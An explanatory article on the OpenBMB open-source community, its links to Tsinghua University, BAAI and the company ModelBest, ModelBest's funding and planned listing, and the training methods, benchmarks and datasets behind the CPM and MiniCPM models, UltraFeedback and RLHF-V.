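# OpenBMB: the open-source large-model community of Tsinghua University and ModelBest

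## Who founded OpenBMB and who runs it

OpenBMB, short for Open Lab for Big Model Base, is a Chinese open-source community that publishes language models, software for training and running them, and datasets. It grew out of THUNLP, the natural language processing laboratory of Tsinghua University in Beijing, with early backing from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute. Its best-known releases today are the MiniCPM models, which are small enough to run on a phone or in a car. ModelBest (面壁智能), a company that came out of THUNLP in 2022, develops these models. The laboratory, the community and the company are easy to confuse because they share people and a history.

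A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters are the numbers it learns in training, and a "2B" model has two billion of them. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict tokens across a very large body of text before developers adapt it to a particular job. Open weights are trained parameters that anyone can download, with or without the training data and code.

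### CPM-1 and CPM-2

The Tsinghua group released two models before OpenBMB had a name. The first, CPM (Chinese Pre-trained Language Model), came out in December 2020 and has usually been called CPM-1 since a successor appeared. That spring, OpenAI had announced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that could pick up many tasks from a few examples in its input, sometimes from none. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2020) explained in *CPM* that GPT-3 was of limited use for Chinese because English made up 93% of its training text by word count and OpenAI had not made its parameters public. Other groups had built Chinese models, but Zhang's group thought them too small to do much.

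Their own model had 2.6 billion parameters, about one sixty-seventh as many as GPT-3. They trained it for two weeks on 64 Nvidia V100 chips, using 100 GB of Chinese text: roughly 40 GB from encyclopedias, 39 GB from web pages, 10 GB each from stories and news, and 1 GB from dialog. The group knew of no larger Chinese language model at the time. They put the code and the parameters online.

Some of the work was specific to Chinese. Earlier models mostly split Chinese text into single characters, which loses meaning because Chinese words usually have several. CPM's vocabulary also included whole words. Individual words also tend to appear less often in Chinese text than in English, so the group kept training stable by using batches of about 3 million tokens, compared with 1 million for the GPT-3 version closest in size.

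CPM-1 was a base for other researchers to build on, and its own results were mixed. To test classification without task-specific training, the group wrote each possible label into a sentence and chose the sentence the model scored as most likely. CPM-1 was right 70% of the time on news headlines, with four labels to choose from. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it was right 44% of the time, not far above the 37% that a program would get by always answering "neutral". It did badly on reading comprehension, giving the exact answer on one standard test in 1.3% of cases with no example and 3.7% with one. The group noticed that its answers tended to ramble and repeat themselves.

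CPM-2 followed in June 2021 in two versions, one with 11 billion parameters and one with 198 billion. The larger version was a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each token. The complaint was now about cost rather than language. In *CPM-2*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2021) wrote that most users and researchers could no longer afford the largest models, which needed weeks of pre-training on thousands of chips, hundreds of gigabytes of storage for every adapted copy, and several chips just to run.

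To save on pre-training, they started each stage from the model produced by the previous one. They trained it first on Chinese alone, then on a mix of one part English to two parts Chinese, a ratio that kept it from losing its Chinese. They then copied it several times to make the experts of the 198-billion-parameter version. To save on storage, they used prompt tuning, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged and trains only a short string of extra tokens placed in the input. For CPM-2 that meant adjusting 409,600 numbers, or 0.0037% of the total. Prompt tuning cut chip memory use by up to half, but it lowered scores by a point or two on most tasks and by six points on a search-ranking task, and training took longer overall. To run the model, they wrote a toolkit that moves parts of it in and out of a single chip's memory as needed.

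The 11-billion-parameter version of CPM-2 scored 198 on a Chinese benchmark scaled so that the smallest model in Google's multilingual mT5 family scores 100. The largest mT5, with 13 billion parameters, scored 190. On elementary-school math problems, CPM-2 scored 69% and mT5 scored 62%. The group could not test CPM-2 against PanGu-α, a Chinese model with 200 billion parameters, because its developers had not released the weights, a problem the group had also had with GPT-3.

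### BAAI and the two accounts of the founding

BAAI was involved in this early work. Both papers give one shared affiliation, "Tsinghua University & BAAI". CPM-2 was also trained on WuDaoCorpus, a collection of 2.3 TB of cleaned Chinese text and 300 GB of English, and WuDao was BAAI's name for its large-model program. 李 (2026), in *200亿估值清华系独角兽加入AI上市潮 面壁智能启动IPO*, a report for the financial newspaper STAR Market Daily, uses the name for CPM too, calling the model "WuDao Wenyuan" CPM and dating it to 2021, a little after the CPM paper came out.

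On an undated *About Us* page in the documentation of BMInf, an early toolkit, OpenBMB describes itself as "founded and supported by" BAAI and Tsinghua University. The page lists Liu Zhiyuan, a Tsinghua computer scientist and a corresponding author on both CPM papers, as manager. It also lists eight members, including Zeng Guoyang, who co-wrote both papers. Five of these nine people co-wrote the CPM-1 paper. Sun Maosong, the last author on both papers, is not listed. OpenBMB's stated purpose continues CPM-2's work by aiming to speed up the training, tuning and running of models with more than 10 billion parameters and to make them easier to use.

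By 2024 OpenBMB had changed the founders it named. Its GitHub profile credits "ModelBest Inc (面壁智能) & TsinghuaNLP" and does not mention BAAI. This wording dates from February 2024 or later, since the same page lists code for a paper from that month. In about spring 2024, OpenBMB used an identical sentence on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Its account there was labelled "non-profit" and had 38 models, compared with 173 now. OpenBMB names no founder on its 2026 profile and says only that it "aims to build foundation models and systems towards AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

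The two accounts are hard to reconcile. ModelBest has existed only since August 2022. If OpenBMB was already running by then, the company cannot literally have founded it, though the people who later started the company may well have. 李 writes that Liu began preparing a start-up in 2021, so the two probably shared people well before their names were linked. 李 also describes OpenBMB as a joint initiative of the company and THUNLP, which is the later account.

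OpenBMB does not say on any of these pages why it dropped BAAI. The work may have moved to ModelBest, though that is a guess. OpenBMB replaced BAAI with ModelBest about a year before the United States put BAAI on its Entity List in 2025, so the listing does not explain the change, even though a Chinese project with international users might want distance from a listed organization. Suppliers need a license to send American technology to organizations on the list.

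It is uncertain whether any formal tie to BAAI remains. Press reports on ModelBest's finances in 2026 do not name BAAI as an investor, but they list only the prominent investors and would not show a small stake or a research contract. They also do not mention any effect of the Entity List on ModelBest. BAAI's listing does not extend to a company merely because some of its scientists were once affiliated with the institute.

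### ModelBest: people, money and the stock market

Li Dahai, ModelBest's chairman and chief executive, traces the company's history to 2018 and THU-ERNIE, a language model from Liu's team that also drew on a knowledge graph, a database of facts and the relations between them. ModelBest opened in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, with Liu as chief scientist. Li, a former chief technology officer of the question-and-answer site Zhihu, joined in his current roles soon afterwards and brought investment from Zhihu. 智东西's *中国最大端侧模型独角兽，启动IPO* (2026) describes both Li and Liu as co-founders. Liu has kept his post at Tsinghua.

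Zhihu led ModelBest's first investment round, and Zhipu AI, another developer of large models, took part, according to *面壁智能启动IPO* (杨, 2026). Later investors included Huawei's investment arm, Hubble, the Beijing Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund and a venture fund of the chipmaker Loongson. ModelBest closed three rounds in 2025 and another in February 2026, when China Telecom's investment arm invested. It completed a further round on July 15, 2026, with money from national funds, carmakers and enterprises under the central government, 智东西 reported.

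ModelBest reportedly raised more than 5 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, at a valuation above 20 billion yuan. *Edge AI becomes China's next battleground as ModelBest tops US$2.8 billion valuation* (Yu, 2026) gives the valuation in dollars. These figures are widely repeated but uncertain. 李 attributes them to people familiar with the matter. 智东西 gives the half-year total right after describing a round that closed in mid-July, so it is unclear whether the total includes that round. Audited accounts would settle this.

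The company then moved quickly towards a listing. It became a joint-stock company on August 5 and registered for pre-listing guidance with the Beijing office of China's securities regulator on August 11, as 财新网's *端侧模型企业面壁智能启动IPO辅导 最新估值超200亿元* (2026) reported. 智东西 names the Shanghai office, apparently a mistake, since the other reports agree on Beijing. During guidance, a securities firm, here CITIC Securities, prepares the company to apply for a listing, but this does not guarantee approval.

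A rule change partly explains the timing. On June 17 the Shanghai Stock Exchange explained how developers of large models could list on its STAR Market, a board for technology companies, under a standard meant for firms without profits. Shen (2026) reported in *Shanghai clarifies IPO path for cash-hungry AI labs racing against US* that the exchange wanted to help "high-quality" AI companies that do not yet have much revenue. An applicant must have at least one large-model product on the market and in use at scale. 财新网 thought that ModelBest might become the first model developer to list this way, but the company did not specify a board in its filing, according to Gasgoo's *ModelBest Sprints for STAR Market, First On-Device Large Model Stock Awaits Listing* (2026).

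A person close to ModelBest told 财新网 that the company hoped to list by the end of 2026, and that the price of its stock options had doubled after the news spread in early July. No later step, such as a prospectus, appears to have become public by early December, so a listing this year looks unlikely.

ModelBest reported in its filing that it has no controlling shareholder. A company without one can still be controlled through a partnership or a voting agreement. ModelBest's largest shareholder is a limited partnership, Beijing Qingyu Qihang Technology Center (北京清语启航科技中心), with 16.45%. Liu ranks third with 6.79% and Li fourth with 5.92%, according to 中国基金报's *知名AI独角兽面壁智能，启动IPO* (2026). Together, they directly hold 12.71%. Any further influence they have depends partly on who runs the partnership, and the press reports do not name its partners.

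### The community and the company in practice

In practice, OpenBMB and ModelBest are hard to tell apart. For example, 杨 reports that ModelBest released MiniCPM5-2B in July 2026, and users download it from OpenBMB's Hugging Face account. The same account carries papers on robot memory and on putting mathematics into a form computers can check, which look more like the work of a university laboratory than of a company that sells software to carmakers.

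Outsiders tend to credit the company. When a team of Stanford students released a model that turned out to copy one of the MiniCPM series, the press described the original as ModelBest's, and it was ModelBest that received an apology from one of the people who had promoted the copy. (李 puts this in June 2023. 财新网 covered the apology on June 5, 2024, which is the right year.)

Liu, the clearest link between the three organizations, has managed OpenBMB, teaches at Tsinghua, and is chief scientist and a large shareholder of ModelBest. A paper with his name on it could come from any of the three, and the author's affiliation is a better guide to its origin than the account that hosts the files. The early OpenBMB team came largely from the CPM authors, who gave Tsinghua and BAAI as their affiliation. OpenBMB's profiles do not list its contributors' current employers.

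On those profiles, OpenBMB also describes no budget, legal entity of its own or procedure for approving releases. Hugging Face lets account holders choose their own category, so the "non-profit" label does not confirm OpenBMB's legal status. ModelBest develops the MiniCPM models and has raised billions of yuan, so it probably pays for the computing behind them and decides when they are released, but both points are inferences.

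李 comes closest to explaining what ModelBest gets in return. In discussing the company's commercial plans, 李 describes OpenBMB as trading open source for an ecosystem by giving away tools for compressing and running models, which developers then get used to building on. On that reading, OpenBMB is part of ModelBest's business as well as a research community, and how much it continues to give away will depend heavily on ModelBest, which may soon have public shareholders.

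## How the MiniCPM models are built and how good they are

### The turn to small models

OpenBMB's first models needed a server to run. In May 2022, three months before ModelBest opened, the community started training CPM-Ant, a Chinese model with 10 billion parameters, and kept a public log of the run. CPM-Bee, which was the same size but also handled English, followed in 2023. In February 2024, OpenBMB switched to smaller models with MiniCPM, which has a main version with 2.4 billion parameters and a smaller one with 1.2 billion. These counts exclude the embedding table, which turns tokens into numbers.

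Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024) explained in *MiniCPM* that large models cost too much for most researchers to experiment on and do not fit on a phone or an ordinary computer. They also expected much of what they learned from small models to hold for large ones. They all listed Tsinghua or ModelBest as an affiliation.

### Choosing settings on tiny models

Training adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps to lower its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. The learning rate sets how far each step moves the parameters, and the batch size sets how many tokens the model reads per step. Bad settings can waste a whole run, but trying many settings at full size is too expensive, so Hu's group tested them on much smaller models. The group compared this to testing an aircraft in a wind tunnel.

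Tuning a tiny model to find settings for a big one only works if the best settings are the same for both, which is not normally the case. The group used Tensor Programs, a published set of rules for rescaling a network as it gets wider and deeper, to keep the best learning rate steady across sizes. It stayed near 0.01 in models from 40 million to 500 million parameters, and a quick check at 2.1 billion gave a similar result.

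The best batch size did change. In models of 9, 30 and 170 million parameters it grew as the loss $L$ fell:

$$\text{batch size} = \frac{1.21 \times 10^9}{L^{6.24}}$$

Under this formula, a 10% lower loss requires a batch nearly twice as large. The 2.4B model used batches of about 3.9 million tokens.

### The warmup-stable-decay schedule

Developers usually lower the learning rate during training. Most used a cosine schedule, which lowers it along a smooth curve whose end point they had to choose in advance. In tests on a 36-million-parameter model, Hu's group got the lowest loss only when the curve ended exactly when training did. Developers who later decided to train for longer would therefore have lowered the rate too soon.

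Their alternative, warmup-stable-decay (WSD), has three stages. With $\eta$ as the maximum rate, the rate at step $s$ is:

$$\text{WSD}(s)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{s}{W}\,\eta & s<W\\[4pt] \eta & W\le s<T\\[4pt] f(s-T)\,\eta & T\le s\le S\end{cases}$$

The learning rate rises until step $W$, stays at its maximum until step $T$, and then falls until the last step, $S$. The function $f$ describes the fall, and for MiniCPM it halved the rate every 5,000 steps, or about 20 billion tokens.

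Loss falls slowly during the stable stage and sharply once the decay begins, ending at about the level of a cosine run of the same length or lower. The decay needed about 10% of the tokens; 2.5% was too little. A developer can therefore save a copy of the model during the stable stage, run a short decay to get a finished model, and later resume training from the saved copy at the full learning rate.

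The same trick reduces the compute needed to measure how performance depends on the amount of data. Suppose a researcher wants results after 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 tokens per parameter. A cosine schedule requires six separate runs totaling 210 tokens per parameter, while WSD requires one run of 60 and six short decays, for a total of about 81. The saving grows with the number of measurements.

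### How much text a small model can use

Hu's group did exactly this with six model sizes between 40 million and 2 billion parameters, and fitted the results to a standard formula for loss:

$$L(N,D)=C_N N^{-\alpha}+C_D D^{-\beta}+L_0$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $L_0$ is the loss that remains however large both become. The other symbols are constants fitted to the data. Training compute is roughly $6ND$, so the formula gives the best split of a fixed compute budget between a bigger model and more text. The group found that the best split averaged 192 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 under the older rule from DeepMind's 2022 work on its Chinchilla model.

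| Basis | Tokens per parameter | Tokens for a 2.4B model |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla rule | 20 | 48 billion |
| Estimate in the MiniCPM paper | 192 | 461 billion |
| Actual training | 458 | 1.1 trillion |

The estimate of 192 tokens per parameter is shaky because the group's measurements went up only to about 60. Their rough estimate from the published training curves of Meta's Llama 2 was between about 70 and 100. That lower range still supports the claim that the older rule gives small models too little text, but not the figure of 192.

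MiniCPM was trained far past even the group's own optimum, which makes sense because the optimum counts only training compute, while a developer who expects millions of people to run a model also cares about the compute needed for each answer. In one comparison, the group estimated that a 36-million-parameter model could match a 170-million-parameter one with about four times the training compute, and would then need about a fifth as much compute per use.

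### What went into the last stage

Hu's group also changed the training data between stages. They used ordinary web text in the stable stage, then mixed in better material during the decay, including textbooks, school questions, and instructions paired with good answers. Developers normally save such pairs for fine-tuning, a separate stage after pre-training.

On C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, the 2.4B model scored 40.0 without this mixture and 52.6 with it, after identical fine-tuning. Its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose from 27.7 to 42.3. Doubling the fine-tuning of the 1.2B model instead changed its C-Eval score by only 0.3 points. The mixture helped that model too, though its GSM8K score fell slightly.

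The finished 2.4B model averaged 52.3 over 11 benchmarks, compared with 49.0 for Mistral-7B and 41.5 for Llama 2 13B. Much of its advantage came from its scores in Chinese. On the nine English-language tests, Microsoft's Phi-2, a model of similar size, did slightly better (54.4 against 52.6). Hu and colleagues ran the comparison with OpenBMB's own evaluation tool and published the scripts.

### MiniCPM4

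By 2025 the main problem was speed, so *MiniCPM4* (2025) introduced models of 0.5 and 8 billion parameters with several design changes.

In ordinary attention, a model compares each new token with every earlier one, which gets slow in a long document. MiniCPM4's sparse attention groups the earlier text into blocks and compares each new token only with the most relevant blocks. In a text of 128,000 tokens, each token is compared with less than 5% of the rest. The team also filtered its web text more strictly. To test the quality of a batch of text with little compute, they trained a nearly finished model on it during the decay stage, the last stage of training, and checked the model's scores. They trained the 8B model on 8 trillion tokens, while Alibaba used 36 trillion for the comparable Qwen3.

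A low-bit version, BitCPM4, allows each parameter only three possible values, which takes about 1.6 bits instead of the usual 16. To speed up output, the team's inference software uses a small draft model to predict several tokens ahead, and the main model then checks those predictions together. OpenBMB advertised generation more than five times faster on typical device chips, but sparse attention helps much less with short questions than with long inputs.

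OpenBMB added a switchable reasoning mode in MiniCPM4.1, released in September 2025. MiniCPM-SALA, from February 2026, combines sparse attention with a less compute-intensive "linear" kind to handle a million tokens. For the two smaller MiniCPM5 models, however, OpenBMB returned to the standard Llama design, which most existing software can load without changes.

### Models that see and hear

The MiniCPM-V models read images and, in later versions, video. An image encoder turns the picture into a sequence that a language model can process alongside text. MiniCPM-o, which OpenBMB introduced in January 2025, also understands and produces speech, and its version 4.5 can listen while it talks. Many of these models use a language model from another developer. MiniCPM-V 4.6, from May 2026, combines the image encoder SigLIP2 with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-0.8B, according to the AI bench's *MiniCPM-V-4.6*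 (2026), so the quality of the V line is partly due to Alibaba's work.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) scored MiniCPM-V 4.6 at 13 on its Intelligence Index, the highest for any open model under 2 billion parameters. Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 11 in its reasoning mode and used 43 times as many tokens. On MMMU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with images and ten options per question, MiniCPM-V 4.6 got 38%. With MiniCPM-V 4.7, ModelBest introduced an inference method called LES, which it has since used to run a larger model in a phone's limited memory.

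### The densing law

Liu Zhiyuan's group thinks that the shrinking of models follows a regular pattern. Xiao and colleagues set out the "densing law" in *Densing law of LLMs*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in November 2025. They define a model's capability density as

$$\rho=\frac{\hat N}{N}$$

where $N$ is its actual number of parameters and $\hat N$ is the number that a reference model would need for the same benchmark score. If the reference needs 6 billion parameters to reach a score and a new model does it with 3 billion, the new model's density is 2.

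To find $\hat N$, the group trained a family of small reference models and worked out how their loss on the benchmark answers falls with size. They then fitted a curve from loss to score, and read it backwards to find the size that matches a given score. Across 51 open models, the highest density available doubled about every 3.5 months. Put the other way round, the parameters needed for a fixed level of performance halve in that time. Over a year the need falls by a factor of

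$$2^{12/3.5}\approx 10.8$$

so a job that takes 8 billion parameters today would take about 0.74 billion a year from now.

If test questions leak into training data, a model's scores and measured density rise without the model becoming more capable. Xiao's group repeated the measurement on MMLU-CF, a knowledge test rebuilt to keep leaked questions out, and still found that density grew exponentially. That result addresses leaked questions, but training on similar questions could also inflate density. MiniCPM's scores jumped when its developers added school questions late in training, which is legitimate but probably raises exam scores more than general usefulness.

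Density is a relative measure, so using a reference family that is half as efficient at every size doubles every density but does not change the growth rate. However, the reference models all have fewer than a billion parameters. For a strong model, $\hat N$ comes from extending their curve far beyond anything the group trained. If the curve bends there, both the density and the measured growth rate will be wrong.

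The law is weakest as a forecast. Two more years at this pace would take the 0.74 billion parameters down to about 6 million, which is hard to believe for any task that requires knowing many facts, since the facts have to be stored somewhere. The authors expect the trend to last for a long time because so much money and talent is going into the field, and they accept that researchers will need new benchmarks as models master the old ones. That investment is a reason to expect continued progress but not any particular rate, so the law is best read as a description of open models since 2023.

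### MiniCPM5

The MiniCPM5 models keep the stable and decay stages from 2024 and add much more training afterwards. For the 2B model, OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5 2B* lists 400 billion tokens of worked reasoning, more than a third of the 2024 model's entire training data. The developers then trained 16 specialist models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. They merged these through on-policy distillation, in which the final model writes an answer and training moves its probabilities for each token towards those of the relevant specialist. OpenBMB credits these two steps with gains of about 11 points on reasoning and general tests, and 7 on tests of multi-step tool use.

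ModelBest and OpenBMB published the 2B model on September 8, 2026, according to 智东西's *2B参数！国产“小钢炮”模型开源，打赢12B谷歌Gemma 4* (2026). The same article reports more than 50 million total MiniCPM downloads by August, apparently the company's count. OpenBMB's page for the 1B model listed 99,342 downloads for the previous month. Download counts include repeat and automated downloads, so they are a poor measure of the number of users.

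OpenBMB compared MiniCPM5-2B with eight other small models on 34 tests. MiniCPM5-2B averaged 53.9, ahead of Alibaba's larger Qwen3.5-4B at 51.1. The next best model in its size class averaged 33.2. But Qwen3.5-4B won all five tests of general knowledge, as eWeek's *MiniCPM5-2B Tops Larger AI Models in OpenBMB Tests* pointed out.

OpenBMB also marks which scores it took from Artificial Analysis and which it produced itself. On the six tests where both models' scores come from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-2B beats Qwen3.5-4B on two and loses on four. It wins 18 of the other 28. The six tests lean towards knowledge, where MiniCPM5-2B is weak, so the difference doesn't prove bias, but the in-house average probably overstates the model's performance a little.

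Artificial Analysis has also scored each MiniCPM5 model on its overall index, which it revises often:

| Model | Date of score | Index version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-1B, without reasoning | May 2026 | Not stated, before 4.1 | 17.9 |
| MiniCPM5-1B, with reasoning | Not stated | 4.3.2 | 9, possibly an estimate |
| MiniCPM5-2B | September 2026 | 4.1.1 | 23 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | September 2026 | 4.2 | 15 |
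| MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B | December 2026 | Not stated, probably 5.0 | 11 |

Scores from different versions of Artificial Analysis' tests are not comparable. The 2B model's score fell from 23 to 15, although the model had not changed, because version 4.2 added harder office tasks and, as Artificial Analysis (2026) explained, dropped a science test that the best models had mastered. The 15B model's score of 11 does not show that it is worse than the 2B model. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, which uses another set of tests.

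Comparisons within one version are more useful, and in these the MiniCPM5 models do very well for their size. The 1B model scored 17.9, which was 7.4 points above the next open model of its size or smaller (Artificial Analysis, *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model*, 2026). Artificial Analysis' *MiniCPM5-1B vs MiMo-V2.5-Pro* gives the later score for the 1B model's reasoning mode.

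On version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked the 2B model first among open models under 4 billion parameters, level with an estimated score for Qwen3.5-9B. But on a test of factual recall it answered only 8% of questions correctly, half the rate of Qwen3.5-9B. It declined to answer most of the questions, which avoided many wrong answers. This matters for the densing law because a model with 2.6 billion parameters has caught up with one of 9 billion on overall score but is still well behind on stored facts.

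The newest model, MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, is a mixture of experts that uses about 2.5 billion of its 15 billion parameters for each token. Artificial Analysis ranks it above Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B, which scored 6. K2 Horizon MoVA, which has 36 billion parameters, scored 14. In ModelBest's own comparison on 36 tests, most of them run in-house, the 15B model averaged 64.4 and came first of 11 models, just ahead of Qwen3.5-27B at 63.2, according to 新浪科技's *刚刚，面壁智能开源端侧新王炸！2.5B 的速度，IMO &amp; CMO 金牌的脑子* (2026).

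Its most striking results are in mathematics. The model scored 123 out of 126 on the 2026 Chinese Mathematical Olympiad, which the Chinese Mathematical Society recognized as a gold-medal score by the student standard. It worked without human help under the contestants' limit of four and a half hours a day, and only one contestant did better, according to 第一财经's *首个双奥数金牌端侧模型* (2026), an item tagged as advertising. On the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad it scored 32 out of 42, three points above the gold line. That test was offline and had no invigilator, and two mathematicians marked it. In both olympiads, the model wrote a proof, looked for gaps and revised it, which takes far more computing than a single answer.

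One model cannot confirm a growth rate, although 每日经济新闻's *奥数双金牌级推理落地，端侧AI成本曲线再下探* (2026) cites an industry view that the result confirms the densing law again. It is also unclear which size to count, because the model stores 15 billion parameters but uses only 2.5 billion per token. Under the law, that sixfold difference equals about nine months of progress.

The model can take a long time to finish a task on a phone. 新浪科技 reports a speed of 30 tokens per second on an iPhone 18 Pro Max when the model is limited to about 3 GB of memory, and 52 without that limit. At 3 GB, the phone cannot hold all the experts in memory at once, so the software predicts which ones the next layer will use and loads them early. Artificial Analysis found that the model writes about 84,000 tokens per task on its index, which would take 27 to 47 minutes at these speeds.

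## Tools, datasets and alignment research

### Early toolkits

OpenBMB's first toolkits continued the work from CPM-2 on making large models usable with few chips. BMTrain spreads a model over several graphics cards during training so that no card has to hold all of it. *On Efficient Training of Large-Scale Deep Learning Models* (2023) dates BMTrain to 2021. BMCook shrinks a trained model, for example by storing its parameters in fewer bits or removing the less useful ones. BMInf runs a trained model on a card with too little memory to hold it. Conference papers on BMCook and BMInf followed in 2022, and the survey *Understanding LLMs* (2024) lists both.

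BMInf keeps part of the model on the graphics card and the rest in the computer's ordinary memory. A model runs its layers in order. When it needs a layer that is not on the card, BMInf copies the layer across, then reuses the space for a later one. Storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16 halves both the space the parameters take up and the amount of data to copy.

Keeping part of a model in main memory slows it down. A model with 10 billion parameters takes up about 10 GB at 8 bits. If a 6 GB graphics card holds 5 GB of it, the computer must copy the other 5 GB from main memory for every token the model writes. At 12 GB per second, a plausible rate for an older desktop computer, that takes about 0.4 seconds, so a rough estimate of the top speed is two or three tokens per second. Reading a prompt is slowed much less, because the model handles many tokens in one pass and the computer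 copies each layer only once. ModelBest's 2026 software for running a 15-billion-parameter model on a phone makes a similar trade-off between speed and memory.

### UltraFeedback

By 2023 the leading companies were training their chat models on people's judgments of which answers were better. Open-source developers had little data of this kind because it is slow and expensive to collect. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 instead of people to judge the answers. Most of them worked at Tsinghua, and one was at ModelBest.

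UltraFeedback uses 63,967 prompts from six existing datasets. About 20,000 came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations shared by ChatGPT users, and 10,000 each from UltraChat and Evol-Instruct, which consist of machine-written instructions. FLAN added a wide range of standard language tasks. TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and FalseQA, whose questions rest on false premises, were included to test truthfulness. Because UltraFeedback contains every TruthfulQA question, TruthfulQA is no longer a fair test for models trained on the full dataset.

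Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answered each prompt. The pool ranged from GPT-4 to the small Alpaca-7B. It included strong and weak members of the same model family so that writing style would not reveal an answer's quality. Each model also received an instruction such as to express uncertainty or to state its confidence as a percentage.

GPT-4 then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty about uncertainty, and helpfulness. It received all four answers to a prompt together, with a description of what each score meant, and had to give reasons for its scores. In a separate request for each answer, GPT-4 wrote a critique and gave an overall score from 1 to 10.

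One of the prompts asks when it is best to take vitamin D supplements. For following the instruction, GPT-4 gave these scores:

| Model that answered | Score | GPT-4's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 3 | Lacks detail |
| GPT-4 | 4 | Could say more about what affects the timing |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 5 | Comprehensive |
| UltraLM-13B | 5 | Considers individual circumstances |

Judged on this quality alone, the four answers would yield five preference pairs, since the two tied for the top score don't form a pair. In one pair, Llama's long list of guidelines is the "chosen" answer and Falcon's two sentences are the "rejected" one. Cui's group instead averaged each answer's scores for all four qualities before forming pairs, which produced 340,025 pairs across the dataset.

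The example also shows how such scores can go wrong. UltraLM got full marks for an answer with doubtful advice about taking a single dose once a week, while GPT-4 lost a point for being brief. Truthfulness is scored separately but makes up only a quarter of the average. Cui and colleagues warned that AI judges can favor certain lengths and styles.

#### From scores to training

Developers can use the pairs to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a number. Cui's group built one called UltraRM from Llama 2 13B. For a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, training lowers

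$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)-m\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The margin $m$ grows with the gap between the two scores, so the reward model has to separate a very good answer from a bad one more clearly than from a decent one.

UltraRM picked the answer that people preferred in 71.0% of cases, averaged over four sets of human comparisons. The best open rival tested on all four sets averaged 60.1%. UltraRM was also trained on human data from three of those four sources, so a version trained on UltraFeedback alone, which scored 66.8%, is a better measure of what the dataset contributes.

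The group used UltraRM to pick the best of 16 answers from the chat model UltraLM-13B, which raised UltraLM's win rate against an older OpenAI model from 76.5% to 91.5%. They also trained UltraLM by reinforcement learning, with UltraRM's score as the reward.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chat model on the pairs themselves:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right)$$

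Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability assigned by a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\beta$ is a constant. Training makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with the frozen copy as the baseline. Hugging Face trained its Zephyr-7B model this way on UltraFeedback in 2023, and the Allen Institute for AI did the same with its Tülu 2 models.

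Zephyr's developers relied on the overall scores, some of which were wrong. The data company Argilla noticed answers with a score of 10 next to a scathing critique. It published a version of the dataset that ranked answers by the average of the four separate scores, and OpenBMB corrected the overall scores in December 2023. Cui's group had also found that a reward model trained with the overall scores did 3 points worse on one of the human test sets than one trained with the separate scores. They attributed the separate scores' advantage to the finer scoring and to GPT-4 seeing the answers side by side. The faulty overall scores may also have contributed if the model that used them was trained before the correction.

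#### How far GPT-4 agrees with people

Three students judged 400 pairs of answers, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. The students agreed with one another slightly less often than GPT-4 agreed with them, so GPT-4 predicted a person's preference about as well as another person did.

GPT-4 also judged the finished chat model, which is somewhat circular. People who checked 266 of these comparisons gave the model an average win rate of 64.3%, compared with GPT-4's 67.3%. The averages are close partly because large differences on individual tests cancel out. On one test people gave the model 46.3% and GPT-4 gave it 61.0%, while on another their figure was 11 points higher than GPT-4's.

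Models trained on UltraFeedback learn to be useful and accurate, but learn little about refusing harmful requests. Cui and colleagues did not deliberately include conversations about safety, and warned that models trained on the data could still produce toxic or unethical output for a user who sought it.

### RLHF-V and RLAIF-V

Models that describe photographs often mention things that are not there. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) had people correct these errors rather than rank whole answers. They took answers from Muffin, an image model built on a 13-billion-parameter language model, and rewrote only the wrong parts. Each training pair consists of the original answer, marked as rejected, and the corrected one, marked as chosen. Since the rest of the wording is identical, the model learns mainly from the correction.

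The group collected about 1,400 pairs, with 2.65 corrections each on average. Objects accounted for 41% of the corrections, positions for 20% and numbers for 17%. Training used a form of DPO that gives the corrected words five times the weight of the others, and took less than an hour on eight Nvidia A100 chips.

Five months later, *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2024) replaced the annotators with open models. The model in training writes several answers to the same question. A language model splits each answer into single claims, such as "The clock reads around 11:20", and turns each claim into a yes-or-no question. A second image model answers these questions, and the method selects the answer with fewer rejected claims. When people checked the selections, the chosen answer was at least as good as the other in 96.7% of pairs, compared with 66.7% when the same kind of model scored whole answers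 at once. Training ran for four rounds, with 4,000 prompts in each.

| Model | Source of feedback | Answers with a false object | Answers with any false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | People (RLHF-V) | 50.5% → 12.2% | 74.7% → 55.5% |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | LLaVA-NeXT 34B (RLAIF-V) | 54.5% → 10.5% | 67.1% → 44.5% |
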